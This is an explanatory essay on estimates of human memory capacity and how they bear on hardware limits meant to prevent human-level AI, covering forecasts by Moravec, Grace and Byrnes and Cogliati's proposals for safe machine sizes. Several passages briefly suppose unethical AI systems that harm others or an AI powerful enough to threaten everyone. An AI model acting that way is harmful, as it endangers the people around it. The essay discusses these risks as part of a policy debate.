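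The price of RAM can't fall 1,400-fold in the three years left in the 2020s. If it started falling tenfold every five years again, 100 terabytes would cost $1,000 in about 2042. At the slower rates since 2010, that would take until between 2070 and 2085. Moravec would have come much closer if he had counted disk storage, since 100 terabytes of it cost $3,000 in 2015. His forecast therefore missed by a factor of three if the machine can keep its memories on a disk, and by a factor of 1,400 if it needs to keep them in RAM.

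Grace reports that by 2009 Moravec had revised his date and expected the gap to take another 20 or 30 years to close, because costs had fallen more slowly since 1990. The date also depends heavily on the price a forecaster considers affordable. Using Moravec's estimate of the brain but a price of $1 million instead of $1,000, Grace got a date more than a decade earlier than his. With Moravec's figure for the brain's speed, computation to match it already cost about $3 an hour in 2015. With other people's figures, the cost was as high as a trillion dollars an hour, and the date when hardware would match the brain fell somewhere in what Grace called "a half-century long haze".

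The memory estimates spread the dates even further apart. A home computer could hold Landauer's 125 megabytes in RAM by 2000, and Byrnes's 100 gigabytes costs $1,400 even during a shortage. If either figure is enough, the hardware date has already passed without anyone building a human-level machine on a home computer. Grace pointed out that if people were sure the date had passed uneventfully, they could rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important, and should perhaps expect human-level AI later than they otherwise would. So a low estimate of the memory needed doesn't necessarily mean that human-level AI will come soon. Forecasters may need to count missing ideas instead, and they can't tell from memory prices how long those will take to find.

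### Whether a gaming card is enough

Of the uses for such an estimate, hardware controls depend most on the exact figure, because a rule has to set a specific limit. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an RTX 4090, could run human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. Shops had already sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s, apparently mostly to individuals, and he thought controlling AI on such machines would take extraordinary measures such as totalitarian surveillance.

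Byrnes kept both probabilities when he raised his memory limit from 10 gigabytes to 100 in June 2024, although the card holds only 24. He explained that "I already had a bunch of wiggle room on that". He also expected clever researchers to have many ways around a memory bottleneck if there was one. He worried more about other things, such as researchers failing to discover some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensating with much larger machines. The third doubt on his list was that he was wrong about memory and a machine would need 10 to 100 terabytes.

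The explanation is only partly convincing. His argument had a wide margin on how fast the card reads its memory, but a margin of only 2.4 times on how much the card holds, and he raised the limit by a factor of ten. The fact that 100 gigabytes is an upper limit helps him more. If, for illustration, the true figure were equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 100 gigabytes on a logarithmic scale, the chance that 24 gigabytes is enough would be 69%, not far below his 75%.

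Byrnes also made the claim about a whole PC, which has ordinary RAM as well as the memory on the card. An owner could install another 128 gigabytes of RAM for about $1,800 at late 2026 prices, but it is slower than the card's memory. The usual kind transfers eight bytes six billion times a second on each of two channels, or 96 gigabytes a second in all. Reading 100 gigabytes would take about a second, and Byrnes allowed only 0.3 seconds for a thought. The PC could still manage if it left most of its knowledge unused at any moment, as he thinks people do.

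The earlier error calculation makes it much less likely that the card has enough memory. With a useful fraction between a thousandth and one, the chance that 24 gigabytes would hold everything useful is only about 1.5%. Lowering the bottom of that range to a millionth, to allow for Landauer's result, raises the chance to 36%. The increase comes entirely from a different guess about how much of the brain is redundant. A government deciding whether to regulate gaming cards would have to guess this too.

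### Where to set a limit

In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Josh Cogliati tried to work out which computers are too small to be dangerous. He compared the problem with nuclear safety, where engineers can calculate how much uranium they can safely bring together. Nobody can calculate a similar limit for computers, so he ranked some familiar machines by judgement.

| Machine | Memory | Cogliati's judgement |
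|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s | 64 kilobytes | Almost certainly safe |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s | 8 megabytes | Probably safe |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer | 4 gigabytes | Unknown |
| Watson, an IBM system of 2011 | 16 terabytes | Probably dangerous |
| One of the ten fastest supercomputers | 1,000 terabytes | Almost certainly dangerous |

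He is confident about the Commodore because a normal vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit in its memory without compression, even before adding what the words mean. His argument about the Cray is weaker. Programmers have had machines that powerful for about half a century without creating human-level AI, but that could just mean they didn't know how.

The smallest machine he considers probably dangerous has about two million times as much memory as the largest he considers probably safe, so any limit between them is a guess. He thinks the limit should be at most a thousandth of the dangerous level, because people can connect many small computers to make a large one. A thousandth of Watson's memory is 16 gigabytes, about as much as an ordinary PC has. He concludes that desktop computers would probably have to be substantially less powerful than a Raspberry Pi.

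In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* (May 2026), Cogliati argued that a hardware limit chosen under so much uncertainty could do harm. He assumes that any human-level AI needs some minimum amount of hardware, and that an ethical one that can avoid harming others has its own minimum. An ethical system could probably be made smaller by removing the parts that work out who might get hurt, so the second minimum is probably higher. If a government sets its limit between the two, it allows only unethical systems, so lowering a limit could make people less safe.

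One commenter replied that the gap makes no difference, because an AI powerful enough to threaten everyone would almost never turn out ethical by chance. Cogliati accepted that his argument fails if the chance of surviving such a system is practically zero, but he thinks it still works if the chance is more like 10%. Another commenter pointed out that the size of the gap depends on what researchers know. An ethical system might need 1,000 times the minimum hardware today, but only twice the minimum once researchers understand these systems better. Cogliati answered that he meant the lowest amounts possible with any technology, which may be impossible to determine.

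Cogliati's argument depends heavily on the size of the gap. Suppose a government sets the limit at its best estimate of the first minimum, and that estimate is as uncertain as the range calculated earlier, which is 3.3 orders of magnitude wide. There is then a 50% chance that the limit is low enough to prevent human-level AI altogether. If an ethical system needs twice the hardware, the chance that the limit falls in the gap is about 12%. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the chance is nearly 50%, so almost every limit that fails to prevent human-level AI would permit only the unethical kind. Cogliati does not estimate the gap, so he has described a real possibility without showing that it is likely.

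The limits people have proposed are mostly about speed. Cogliati cites a suggestion from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, to restrict chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, or hardware capable of 15,840 trillion operations a second. The speed rule alone would allow about 190 RTX 4090 cards, with a total of 4.6 terabytes of memory. That is 46 times Byrnes's upper limit for what a person knows, but a thirteenth of the capacity of the brain's synapses. Cogliati thinks MIRI probably meant to prevent superintelligence rather than human-level AI. If so, estimates of human memory are the wrong figures for judging its limit.

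A limit on large data centres is easier to defend, at least at first, because the biggest AI systems of 2026 run there and a government can find a data centre more easily than a gaming PC. But Byrnes argued that even if only a few closely monitored organisations could train a human-level AI, its parameters would end up on the dark web sooner or later. After that, the limit would have to apply to every computer that could run the AI, and the memory estimates leave the size of those computers uncertain.

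Cogliati notes that Yudkowsky has proposed shutting down large clusters of processors and then continuing to lower the limit. This avoids having to know the right figure in advance, but it leaves open where to stop. If the lowest estimates are right, the limit would eventually have to cover home computers. Cogliati (2025) wrote that he would gladly accept this if it removed existential risks such as uncontrolled AI and nuclear bombs, and that he would exchange his own computer, with 24 gigabytes of RAM, for one with 512 kilobytes and a floppy drive.
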